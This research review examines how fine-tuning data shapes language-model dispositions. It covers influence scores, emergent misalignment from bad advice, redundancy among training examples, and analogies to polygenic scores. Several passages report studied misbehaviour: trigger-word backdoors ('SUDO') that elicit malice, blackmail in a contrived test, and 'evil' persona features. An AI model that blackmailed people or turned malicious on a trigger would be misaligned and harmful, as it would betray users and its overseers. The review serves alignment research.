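Removing the least influential examples raised misalignment because the stronger examples then made up a larger share of the training. The scores for car and education advice also separated strong from weak examples. But the method was weak as a repair, since a model trained without the most influential fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

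Choosing a small part of the data to train on had much larger effects. A random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset, but the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. They also divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each, to check that the scores were useful across their whole range. Misalignment rose fairly steadily with influence, from about 20 percentage points below the result for a random tenth to about 20 points above it.

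Paulo and colleagues found that training on larger sets of low-influence examples still produced misaligned models, although misalignment barely rose when they used only the least influential 1%, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. Training on the least influential 20% taught the bad advice itself less thoroughly, and the rate of bad answers about careers fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Part of an example's influence on broad misalignment may therefore come from how well it teaches the narrow task.

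What makes an example influential is still unclear. The most influential examples were more often overconfident and plainly wrong. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, while a low-influence example recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. This trend is the opposite of the one in the OpenAI experiments, where subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. But these properties were only moderately related to influence, and selecting examples by a language model's ratings of such properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

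Another experiment mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, which reads the text, told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. In Rosser and Lee's similar test on risky financial advice, EK-FAC did much worse than a model that read the data. The two studies differ in several ways, including the behaviour term in the influence formula and the share of the data removed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

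### Borrowed scores

Paulo and colleagues repeated the work on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every model became more misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, though by very different amounts. For every model, removing the examples that most influenced it left less misalignment than removing those that influenced it least.

The influence of individual examples differed between models. For the car advice, influence scores from different models mostly had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For the career and education advice, the correlations were lower, and some pairs of models had negative correlations. Scores from two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

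Some of the disagreement is therefore noise in the scores. The standard correction divides the correlation between models by the correlation between seeds. With a correlation of 0.8 between seeds, the range for car advice becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.75, still far below the 0.98 for human genetic effects. This correction assumes that the other models' scores are equally repeatable. It also can't remove errors that the method repeats every time, and nobody has measured the true effect of each example by retraining without that example.

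Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained OLMo. Scores from these other models changed misalignment in the expected direction, but generally less than OLMo's own scores did. The same was true of other models' scores when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the model being trained.

A simple calculation shows why a moderate correlation still has some value. Suppose two models' scores for the same examples follow normal curves and have a correlation of *r*. The top 20% of examples on a model's own scores are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. For the top 20% on the borrowed scores,

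average own score = 1.4 × *r*

If effects are proportional to the model's own scores, filtering with another model's scores multiplies the effect by *r*, the correlation between the two models' scores. With OLMo's own scores for career advice, the gap between removing the least and the most influential examples was about 15 percentage points. Scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with OLMo's would produce a gap of about 7.5 points, and negatively correlated scores would reverse the effect of filtering.

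Model family was an unreliable guide to which model's scores would work best on a new model, since the best scores for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from a different family. Transfer was also asymmetric, so scores from one model could work well on a second model even when scores from the second worked poorly on the first. In genetics, distance from the original population predicts the average loss of accuracy quite well for many traits, but nobody has yet found a comparable measure of distance between models.

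### Small models as substitutes for large ones

Results for whole datasets are more encouraging. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes from scratch on ten collections of text. Six each came from a single kind of source, such as books or Wikipedia, and automated selection methods produced the other four. They measured each model's loss on six test sets.

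A model with 57 million parameters predicted the results of one with 760 million very well on most test sets, while using 175 times less computing power. Across the ten collections, the small model's loss explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the large model's loss on four test sets, 89% on a fifth, and only 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A model with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computing power than the largest, was a poor guide on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The 57-million-parameter model had explained 97% of the variance on TriviaQA, so a substitute can stop working quite suddenly as it gets smaller.

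Some of the small models chose answers no better than chance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the changes in their loss still matched those of the large model. A developer could therefore learn something from a substitute model that doesn't yet visibly show the behaviour, as long as they can measure a continuous quantity like loss.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small image classifiers can be used to identify which training examples matter for a large one. They estimated the effects with TRAK. For the largest ImageNet classifier, estimates from that classifier had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21, and estimates from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19. The small classifiers' estimates were about as good as the large one's, which looks better than the result for bad advice, but all of these scores are low. Khaddaj and colleagues note that more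 accurate methods might depend on model size differently.

There are two other reasons not to apply these results directly to dispositions: the outcome was loss, and the collections differed a lot from one another, which raises R². The models in each comparison also started from random weights and learned from the same data, so they had no earlier training that could change their responses. Two models about to be fine-tuned have usually had very different training already.

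### What earlier training contributes

Researchers can separate the influence of earlier training from that of the fine-tuning data by swapping datasets between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* calls this cross-tuning. It fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. Tulu-2 consists mostly of conversations, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

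The researchers chose these models because their original fine-tuned versions were biased in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17 for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over uncertain ones. On a test of whether believable conclusions distort judgements about logic, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. If the instruction data had caused these differences, swapping the datasets should have reversed them, but most of the OLMo models kept negative scores and most of the T5 models kept positive ones.

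The pattern held for a larger set of biases. The researchers described each fine-tuned model by its scores on 32 biases and checked whether models were more similar when they shared a pretrained model or an instruction dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is 1 when groups are completely separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction dataset and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. The ordering was the same for models that other people had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on two datasets.

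Earlier training therefore had more influence than the fine-tuning data, but even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining data may not be the only cause. Neither instruction dataset was designed to produce a bias, and when two such datasets are used with two very different models, most of the variation will come from the models. In the forecasting benchmark of Chen and colleagues, which includes deliberately flawed datasets, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

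Emergent misalignment also partly reflects earlier training. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained model they were built from, before it was trained as an assistant. They scored how harmless each model's answers to the same questions were, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.30 on two large sets of questions. A question that drew harmful answers from the pretrained model was therefore somewhat more likely to draw them again after training on insecure code or bad advice.

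They also recorded a model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning, and used regression to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. On questions left out of the regression, the activations explained 20% to 50% of the variance. The method requires the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, so it can't yet forecast the effects of an untried dataset. But the result does show that the model's earlier state helps determine where misalignment appears. Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen models with low-rank adapters.

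### The training recipe

A forecast can also fail because the training recipe has changed. Zhang and colleagues found that models usually became more misaligned as their loss on the harmful training data fell. Differences between recipes may therefore matter largely because they change how thoroughly a model learns the data.

They looked for exceptions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which determine how update size changes during training. Some schedules reduced the update size smoothly, while others raised and lowered it in cycles. An exception would be a run that learned the training data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned.

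Some runs seemed to be exceptions by as much as 19 points on a 100-point scale when tested on only 24 questions, but the largest exception was about 4 points with 200 or more questions. Most of the apparent differences came from testing on too few questions. Training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions about harm.

This suggests comparing runs with the same training loss, instead of the same number of steps, when transferring results between recipes. However, the schedules were tested on only one model and one dataset, and full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may behave differently. The same loss also may not be comparable between different models.

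### Whether, which and how much

The presence of an effect seems to transfer between models better than its size or the particular examples that cause it. All three datasets in the bad-advice study made all eleven models misaligned, and 72% of Ye and colleagues' datasets raised the target behaviour in all five other models tested. Scores for individual examples agreed much less across models.

These findings are compatible because the correlation between two models' example scores does not depend on the average score in either model. Suppose three examples add 3, 2 and 1 percentage points of misalignment to one model, and 1, 2 and 3 points to another. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −1, but if the effects add up, the dataset raises misalignment by 6 points in both models. A developer who used the first model's scores to delete the worst example would remove half of the increase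 in the first model but only a sixth of it in the second.

A yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a dataset will make a model more misaligned, also transfers more easily when the effect is strong. If a dataset adds 40 points of misalignment on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models, practically every model will get worse. If it adds 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of models will not get worse, assuming a normal distribution. High transfer rates for datasets with strong effects are therefore weak evidence that the mild side effects most developers worry about will transfer too.

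The size of an effect might still transfer after a simple adjustment. If a new model responds to every dataset half as strongly as an old one, the developer could discover this by training the new model on one dataset whose effect on the old model is known, then halve the other forecasts. Mostafavi and colleagues found something like this in people, where the same genetic variants mattered in each group but had larger effects in some. For models, the adjustment would work only if datasets ranked by effect size kept the same order from one model to the next. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the order mostly holds for effects on loss, but there is much less evidence for dispositions.

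The safest way to choose which examples to remove is to calculate scores on the model that the developer intends to train. Gradient similarity makes this more practical, since in the bad-advice study it ran much faster than EK-FAC and largely agreed with it. But Paulo and colleagues' method samples its answers from an already misaligned model, so the developer has to train on the flawed data once before using the scores to repair it.

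## Effects that are spread out or do not add up

Forecasts from influence functions, datamodels and projection differences are sums, like polygenic scores. These forecasts go wrong if the effect of one example depends on which others the model sees.

### Two examples that each suffice

Suppose either of two training examples is enough to teach a model a habit of flattery, and having both makes no further difference.

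| Examples in the training data | Rise in flattery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | 10 |
| Only B | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

Suppose two training examples, A and B, are each enough to teach a model the same habit. Retraining without A changes nothing because B still teaches the habit, and retraining without B changes nothing either. Each example therefore has a measured effect of zero. A developer who adds these effects would predict that removing both examples also changes nothing, but the retrained model would no longer have the habit.

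The measured effect depends on how often the other example is present. If a datamodel includes each example with probability *p*, A makes a difference only in the runs without B, so

average effect of A = 10 × (1 − *p*)

Suppose either of two training examples alone raises a model's score on some disposition by 10 points, and including both raises it no further. A datamodel estimates each example's effect by averaging over random subsets of the data. The estimate is 5 points if each subset contains half of the data, and 0.1 points if only 1% is missing. A datamodel built from half-sized subsets would detect both examples, but its forecasts would still be wrong. It would predict a rise of 2.5 points with neither example and 12.5 points with both, when the true rises are 0 and 10.

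The opposite error occurs if the model learns the habit only when both examples are present. Removing either one then ends the habit, so each gets an effect of 10 points, and their sum is twice the true total.

Redundancy is harder to detect when many examples teach the same thing. If any hundred of a thousand examples are enough to teach a habit, even a datamodel built from subsets half the size of the training set would assign each of the thousand an effect of zero, because every subset would still contain about 500 of them.

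### Why genetic effects mostly add up

Genes interact too. A Labrador with two copies of one gene variant is yellow, regardless of which version it has of the gene that makes other Labradors black or chocolate. But in 2008 the geneticists William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher reviewed studies of many traits and species and concluded that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it.

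They argued that this can happen even when the genes themselves interact, because of how common the variants are. The flattery example shows how, with two variants in place of the two examples. Suppose each person carries each variant with probability *p*, independently, and carrying either or both adds 1 centimetre to height. Then

variance that a sum can explain = 2*p*(1 − *p*)³

variance due to the interaction = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

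share that a sum can explain = 2(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

| How often each variant or example is present | Share of variance a sum can explain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 2% |

If 10% of people carry each variant, only 1% carry both, the only people for whom adding the two effects gives the wrong height. If 99% carry each variant, adding the effects explains almost nothing, but nearly everyone has the same extra centimetre, so the variants contribute little to differences in height. Interactions are therefore usually a smaller problem for polygenic scores than chance or poor portability.

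A developer who deletes a few examples from a full dataset is in the situation shown in the bottom row, where redundancy has its greatest effect because nearly all the other examples are still present. Developers also want to know what will happen if they remove a thousand examples, whereas geneticists use scores to predict differences between existing people, not the effect of editing out a thousand variants at once.

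### Adding up influences over groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding up the influences of individual examples predicts the effect of removing a whole group, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets, including emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and put similar examples together to make the task hard. They then removed each group in turn and retrained.

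The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they got the size of the effects wrong, usually by underestimating it. The same problem arises when estimating the mean of a list of numbers. If a developer removes *k* of *N* numbers, the influence function predicts (*N* − *k*)/*N* of the true change, which is 75% if a quarter of the numbers are removed. The predictions for all groups of the same size are off by the same factor, so the ranking of those groups is still correct.

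Koh and colleagues also showed that influence functions can rank groups of examples in the wrong order. Suppose *m* identical examples pull a parameter towards 1 while a penalty pulls it towards 0, and it settles at *m*/(*m* + 1). With nine examples, it settles at 0.9. The influence function assigns each example an effect of 0.01, so the predicted effect of removing all nine is 0.09, but the true effect is 0.9. A different parameter that depends on a single example settles at 0.5, and removing that example has a predicted effect of 0.25 and a true effect of 0.5. The influence function therefore ranks the single example above the group of nine, although removing the nine has the larger effect.

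Logistic regression is also a much easier case than a fine-tuned language model, because its loss has a single minimum. For neural networks, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found considerable redundancy among training examples, and no small subset of them was critical to learning a concept.

The bad-advice experiments also suggest redundancy in the training data. Five percent of the data was enough to produce the full rate of misalignment, and Paulo and colleagues recovered most of it with only the most influential 1%, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. Yet removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate only slightly, so the model could become misaligned without the examples that were enough to cause it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't detect interactions between types of examples.

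A group of training examples can have a surprising effect even if the examples don't interact. Kowal and colleagues found that a selected subset of the insecure-code data produced about ten times the "evil" score of the full mixture. But half of that mixture was normal examples, and if these lowered the score, the result could still be the sum of the examples' separate effects.

### Swapping answers instead of removing them

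An experiment by Engels and Nanda comes close to the case where either of two examples is enough on its own. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data and varied the source of the answers. Some answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often produces text doubting that the year is 2026. The others came from OLMo's original dataset and were written by two other models. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date.

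| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | High |
| Dropped | Gemini | High |
| Gemini | OLMo dataset | High |
| OLMo dataset | Gemini | Low |
| Dropped | OLMo dataset | Low |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts made almost no difference when Gemini had also answered the other prompts, but they caused the confusion when the other answers came from the OLMo dataset. A single number therefore can't describe their effect.

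Blackmail in a contrived test scenario followed the same pattern, with 540 prompts that had led to roleplay taking the place of the date prompts. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, was enough to raise the blackmail rate.

Engels and Nanda also mixed the two sets of answers at random. Date confusion then rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it would if every answer had a small separate effect. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that the effects add up and miss the interaction, because every random mixture contains some of each kind of answer to each kind of prompt. These results are preliminary, but they give developers a reason to test the particular groups they plan to remove.

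### Effects that depend on other data

Examples can also change what a model learns from other examples. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 500 malicious answers and 500 harmless answers to the same questions. Each malicious example had a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", at the start of the prompt. In tests on health questions, the models expressed the malicious trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all without it. The contrast between the two sets taught the models when to be malicious, whereas adding up the separate effects of the examples might predict a moderately malicious model.

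The effect of fine-tuning data can also depend on earlier training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". They varied how common misaligned answers were in pretraining, trained the model to give the other kind, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

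On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The same fine-tuning data could therefore have about twice the effect after different pretraining, but only for a task the model hadn't learned well. An artificial task with arbitrary labels is quite different from harmful advice, and Askin and colleagues did not measure interactions between individual examples.

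They also trained ordinary language models on a grid of three subjects, such as medicine, and four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. But fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from any of the tasks brought misalignment close to zero in most cases. The order of training therefore matters, because harmful data makes an aligned model misaligned and good data given afterwards largely reverses the change. If the effects of the two datasets simply added up, the order would make no difference. Genetic variants have no such order, because a person carries all of them from conception.

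### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

Redundancy may also explain why Rosser and Lee could rarely change OLMo's behaviour by filtering its fine-tuning data. They started from OLMo 3 7B after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They trained a low-rank adapter on about 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset. They measured each of the seven behaviours with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers.

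In one test, researchers removed more and more training examples to see when the model would stop presenting both sides of an issue. The habit declined, but no faster when a language model selected the examples to remove than when they were selected at random. One filter, which used a probe for references to ethical theories such as utilitarianism, seemed to succeed. But that training run had barely turned the model into an assistant, and its scores on the other behaviours were also close to those of the starting model.

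Filtering reduced only one behaviour, refusal of harmful requests, and this was also the only behaviour that training on coding problems did not increase. After that training, the model more often used bold text and told users that their feelings are valid, but the increases were smaller than after full fine-tuning. The model began to refuse when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the full dataset that their judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, so removing and adding examples both linked refusal to the same part of the data.

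In the control experiment on risky financial advice, the probe and the language-model judge both succeeded, and the judge did as well as using the known labels to remove exactly the harmful examples. This makes it less likely that the other failures came from poor ranking methods.

Even here, the effects were not proportional to the number of harmful examples. Random removal halved that number but reduced misalignment by only about a quarter. EK-FAC filtering left fewer harmful examples in the data than the activation method did (1,751 versus 1,942), yet the model trained after it was twice as misaligned. Counting harmful examples would therefore have ranked the two methods wrongly, though differences between seeds may explain part of the gap.

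The study has other limits besides its rough imitation of full fine-tuning. If a behaviour appears in half of 100 answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points, so a filter with a modest effect could look useless. The judge was also instructed to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which may not be the best way to find what teaches a model to validate feelings. However, the same approach found 97% of the risky financial advice.

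The most disputed result is that removing bold from the training texts did not make the model use it less. A reader who tried to replicate this with Claude's help objected that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data. The reader found that removing bold from the right data did make the model use it less. In the replication, the starting model used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original study. The reader cautioned that the two sets of questions may have differed and that the replication could contain subtle errors.

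### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning merely elicits an assistant persona that the starting model already has. If so, the effects of examples don't add up, because further examples change little once the model has adopted the persona. Their other explanation is that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the data, in which case the individual effects would be tiny but could still add up.

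Several tests support the persona explanation. The starting model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning and 98% for the released OLMo. Counting only usable answers, or starting the model's reasoning with "Okay", brought the starting model's measured behaviour closer to that of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours closed the whole gap. Much of what seemed to be a new disposition was therefore the model acting more consistently as an assistant.

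The gap remained for refusal, bold text and validating feelings. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let each model continue. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught only refusal and validating feelings. Yet filtering had failed to remove validating feelings, so a behaviour can be hard to filter out even when fine-tuning taught it. Faint signals spread over the data fit that case better than a persona the model already had.

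Rosser and Lee also repeated some experiments with a version of OLMo from before midtraining, which could not act as an assistant at all. If midtraining had created the persona, filtering should have worked better on this version. It did work somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they expected. The gradual decline of the both-sides habit doesn't settle the question either, because a model trained on less data may also act less like an assistant.

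*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can already produce misaligned answers before any harmful fine-tuning. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after training on harmful advice, then strengthened these features one at a time in aligned models that had not had any harmful training. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that normally responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

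That comparison favours the features, since Vetter and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the answers coherent. About 80% of the features they picked as promising did not cause misalignment. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so disturbing the model does not generally cause misalignment. The experiment shows that an existing feature can produce the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works by strengthening that one feature.

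Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. So even if a persona already exists, whether fine-tuning brings it out depends on more than the themes of the data.

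Su and colleagues provide further evidence that models learn behaviours in groups. They used a system prompt to give a model an evil character, then had it answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. Training on these answers caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice. Part of the difference comes from their definition of misalignment, which counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect advice scored near zero on this measure, but studies with broader definitions found substantial misalignment after such training.

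Both explanations probably apply, but to different behaviours. Presenting both sides and leaning liberal seem mostly elicited, refusal seems taught by identifiable examples, and validating feelings seems taught with the effect spread across many examples. It is also hard to assign a behaviour to one stage of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found that they behaved very similarly on most safety tests. This makes supervised fine-tuning a good place to intervene, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of pretraining.

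Filtering can work better against knowledge than against dispositions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered information about biological risks out of pretraining data. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, the filtered models did noticeably worse than unfiltered ones on a test of this knowledge. A model can't easily work out a specific technical fact from unrelated text, but training on coding problems alone can apparently bring out a habit of presenting both sides.

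### Measuring an interaction

A developer who suspects that two groups of examples interact can train on neither, on each one separately and on both, while keeping the rest of the data the same. Then

interaction = (result with both) − (result with only A) − (result with only B) + (result with neither)

For the two flattery examples this is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10, which is the error from adding their separate effects. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, nine runs of each of the four kinds would give the interaction a standard error of 2 points. Those 36 runs are feasible for a small model and a few groups, but not for each of the about 18 million pairs in a dataset of 6,000 examples.

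Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model flatters users in 50% of its answers, and each of two groups of examples multiplies the odds of flattery by four. One group raises the rate to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. The second group seems to add about half as much as the first in percentage points, but the effects add up exactly in log-odds. Rates can't exceed 100%, so some apparent redundancy arises just from measuring in percentage points. A change of scale can't explain Engels and Nanda's results for date confusion, though, because the same answers made almost no difference in one dataset and a large difference in another.

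## Correlated features and hidden causes in the data

A feature of a dataset can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, if that feature usually appears together with the one that does. Geneticists have the same problem with variants, and it misled them for years about a well-known case of recent human evolution.

### How a variant can predict height without affecting it

Suppose a study includes equal numbers of northerners and southerners, and northerners are 2 centimetres taller on average because they eat better. One version of a variant has a frequency of 51% in the north and 49% in the south, and it has no effect on height. Northerners then carry 1.02 copies on average and southerners 0.98. An association study that ignores where people live would estimate

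slope = (covariance of copies and height) / (variance of copies) = 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 centimetres per copy

This error hardly matters for one variant, but a polygenic score adds up many variants. This one makes the average northern score 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 centimetres higher than the southern one. A thousand such variants would produce a gap of 1.6 centimetres, even though none of them affects height. Variants more common in the south also widen the gap, because they get negative slopes.

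Geneticists call this population stratification. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) describes other ways a variant can predict a trait without causing it. If tall people tend to have children with other tall people, the children inherit height-increasing variants from both sides, so having one of these variants predicts having others. Parents' genes can also affect how they raise their children. A variant that makes parents read to their children more could predict a child's schooling even if it has no effect in the child.

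### Height across Europe

From 2012, several groups reported that average polygenic scores for height rise from southern to northern Europe more steeply than chance could explain. They concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. Most used effect estimates from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 studies of 253,288 people of European ancestry.

Two teams repeated the analysis with estimates from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found no north-south gradient. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, found much smaller differences between populations and ranked the populations in a different order. A smaller north-south difference remained when they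 used only the variants most strongly associated with height.

The two sets of effect estimates were very similar, with an r² of 0.78 across 1,652 variants. But variants that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have larger positive effects in GIANT. This pattern explained only 6% of the variance in the differences between the two sets, but it mattered because the biases were in the same direction, so they added up in the scores instead of cancelling out.

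An earlier study of siblings had seemed to confirm the gradient because a programming error left population stratification in the estimates it released. The corrected estimates showed no gradient.

### Comparing siblings

Sibling comparisons are useful because each parent passes on one of their two copies of each stretch of DNA at random, so which sibling gets an extra copy of a variant doesn't depend on the family's ancestry or income. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) applied this method to about 178,000 siblings in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, their mean is 1.5, and the analysis relates their heights to their deviations from that mean, +0.5 and −0.5.

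Estimated genetic effects were smaller when siblings were compared than in an ordinary association study of the same people, by 47% for education, 22% for cognitive ability, 19% for smoking and 10% for height. Estimates for body mass index, blood pressure and most other physical measurements showed little sign of shrinking. Confounding had also made separate traits look related. The genetic correlation between education and body mass index was −0.32 in the ordinary analysis and −0.05 among siblings.

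Using a different test, Howe and colleagues found some evidence of recent selection for height in Britain, but the signal among siblings was about half as strong as in the ordinary analysis. The 2019 studies therefore removed the main evidence for strong selection but did not rule out selection.

The ranking of the variants can also change, which would not happen if every effect shrank by the same proportion. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* reports that variants' direct effects correlated with the standard estimates at 0.74 for education and 0.49 for cognitive ability. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, found that even comparing siblings' polygenic scores generally fails to isolate the direct effects.

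A confounded score can still be useful. Lin (2026) reports in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families. Lin argues that these differences are a legitimate part of a prediction, though researchers need to separate them out to explain how a trait develops.

### Features that occur together in text

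Topic, format, tone and source often go together in training data. Suppose a confident tone raises a model's rate of misaligned answers by 10 percentage points, and medical topics have no effect. If 90% of the medical datasets a forecaster has seen have a confident tone, compared with 20% of the others, then

apparent effect of medical topics = 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 percentage points

A forecast based on topic will work well as long as new medical datasets resemble the old ones. It will be wrong for a medical dataset with a cautious tone. It will also mislead a developer who replaces the medical questions with legal ones but keeps the tone, because the model will be just as misaligned as before.

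Datamodels don't separate correlated features either, and even a correct list of influential examples may explain little. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that someone could trace a model's preference for an animal to the number lists that passed it on and still not see how the lists were related to the preference.

### Accidental cues from separate collections

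Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from several collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to treat incidental features of a collection as cues for that behaviour. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data for Ai2's open model Tülu 3, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of coding problems. The trained model sometimes responds to formally worded questions with code nobody asked for.

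Murray and colleagues found such behaviours with a search tool called SURF. SURF combines short descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian", into test prompts, and a language model scores the answers for a chosen failure. Descriptions that led to high scores get more weight in the next round. SURF found failures in all seven models tested. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Because SURF searches for failures, it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. But most kinds of failure recurred in tens of percent of repeated attempts, even with reworded prompts.

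A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for a likely source of an unwanted behaviour. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that best match the behaviour, then counts the features their prompts share. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with formal, elaborate wording, which suggests a possible cause but doesn't establish it.

To measure the effects, Murray and colleagues changed the style of test questions and kept their content:

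- **Mathematical notation.** In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Most of its answers use a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions made the model use the tool 50% more often, and accuracy fell because the model often made up wrong results for it.
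- **Yes-or-no formatting.** Other training tasks have a distinctive layout and ask for one-word answers. Putting 1,500 reasoning questions into that layout shortened Tülu 3's answers by 70% and reduced its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training, did about as well as before, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

These tests show that the trained model responds to style, but showing which training examples are responsible requires retraining. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues removed some of the 250 examples, or added examples that accept true claims, the retrained models denied fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false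 ones.

### One tendency behind many values

A common cause can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used activations to forecast changes in 265 values, but many of the changes followed a general tendency to refuse requests. For some values, the example answers that most favoured the value were consistently refusals. For instance, a model could show respect for intellectual property by declining to help. A model that refused more often would therefore score higher on many values.

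Suppose half of the values rise by 1 point because a model refuses more, the other half don't rise, and each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The variance between the two halves is 0.25 and the independent variance is 0.09. A forecaster who knew only that refusals would increase could achieve a correlation of

√(0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09)) = 0.86

The correlation covers 265 values, but the forecaster has made only one successful prediction.

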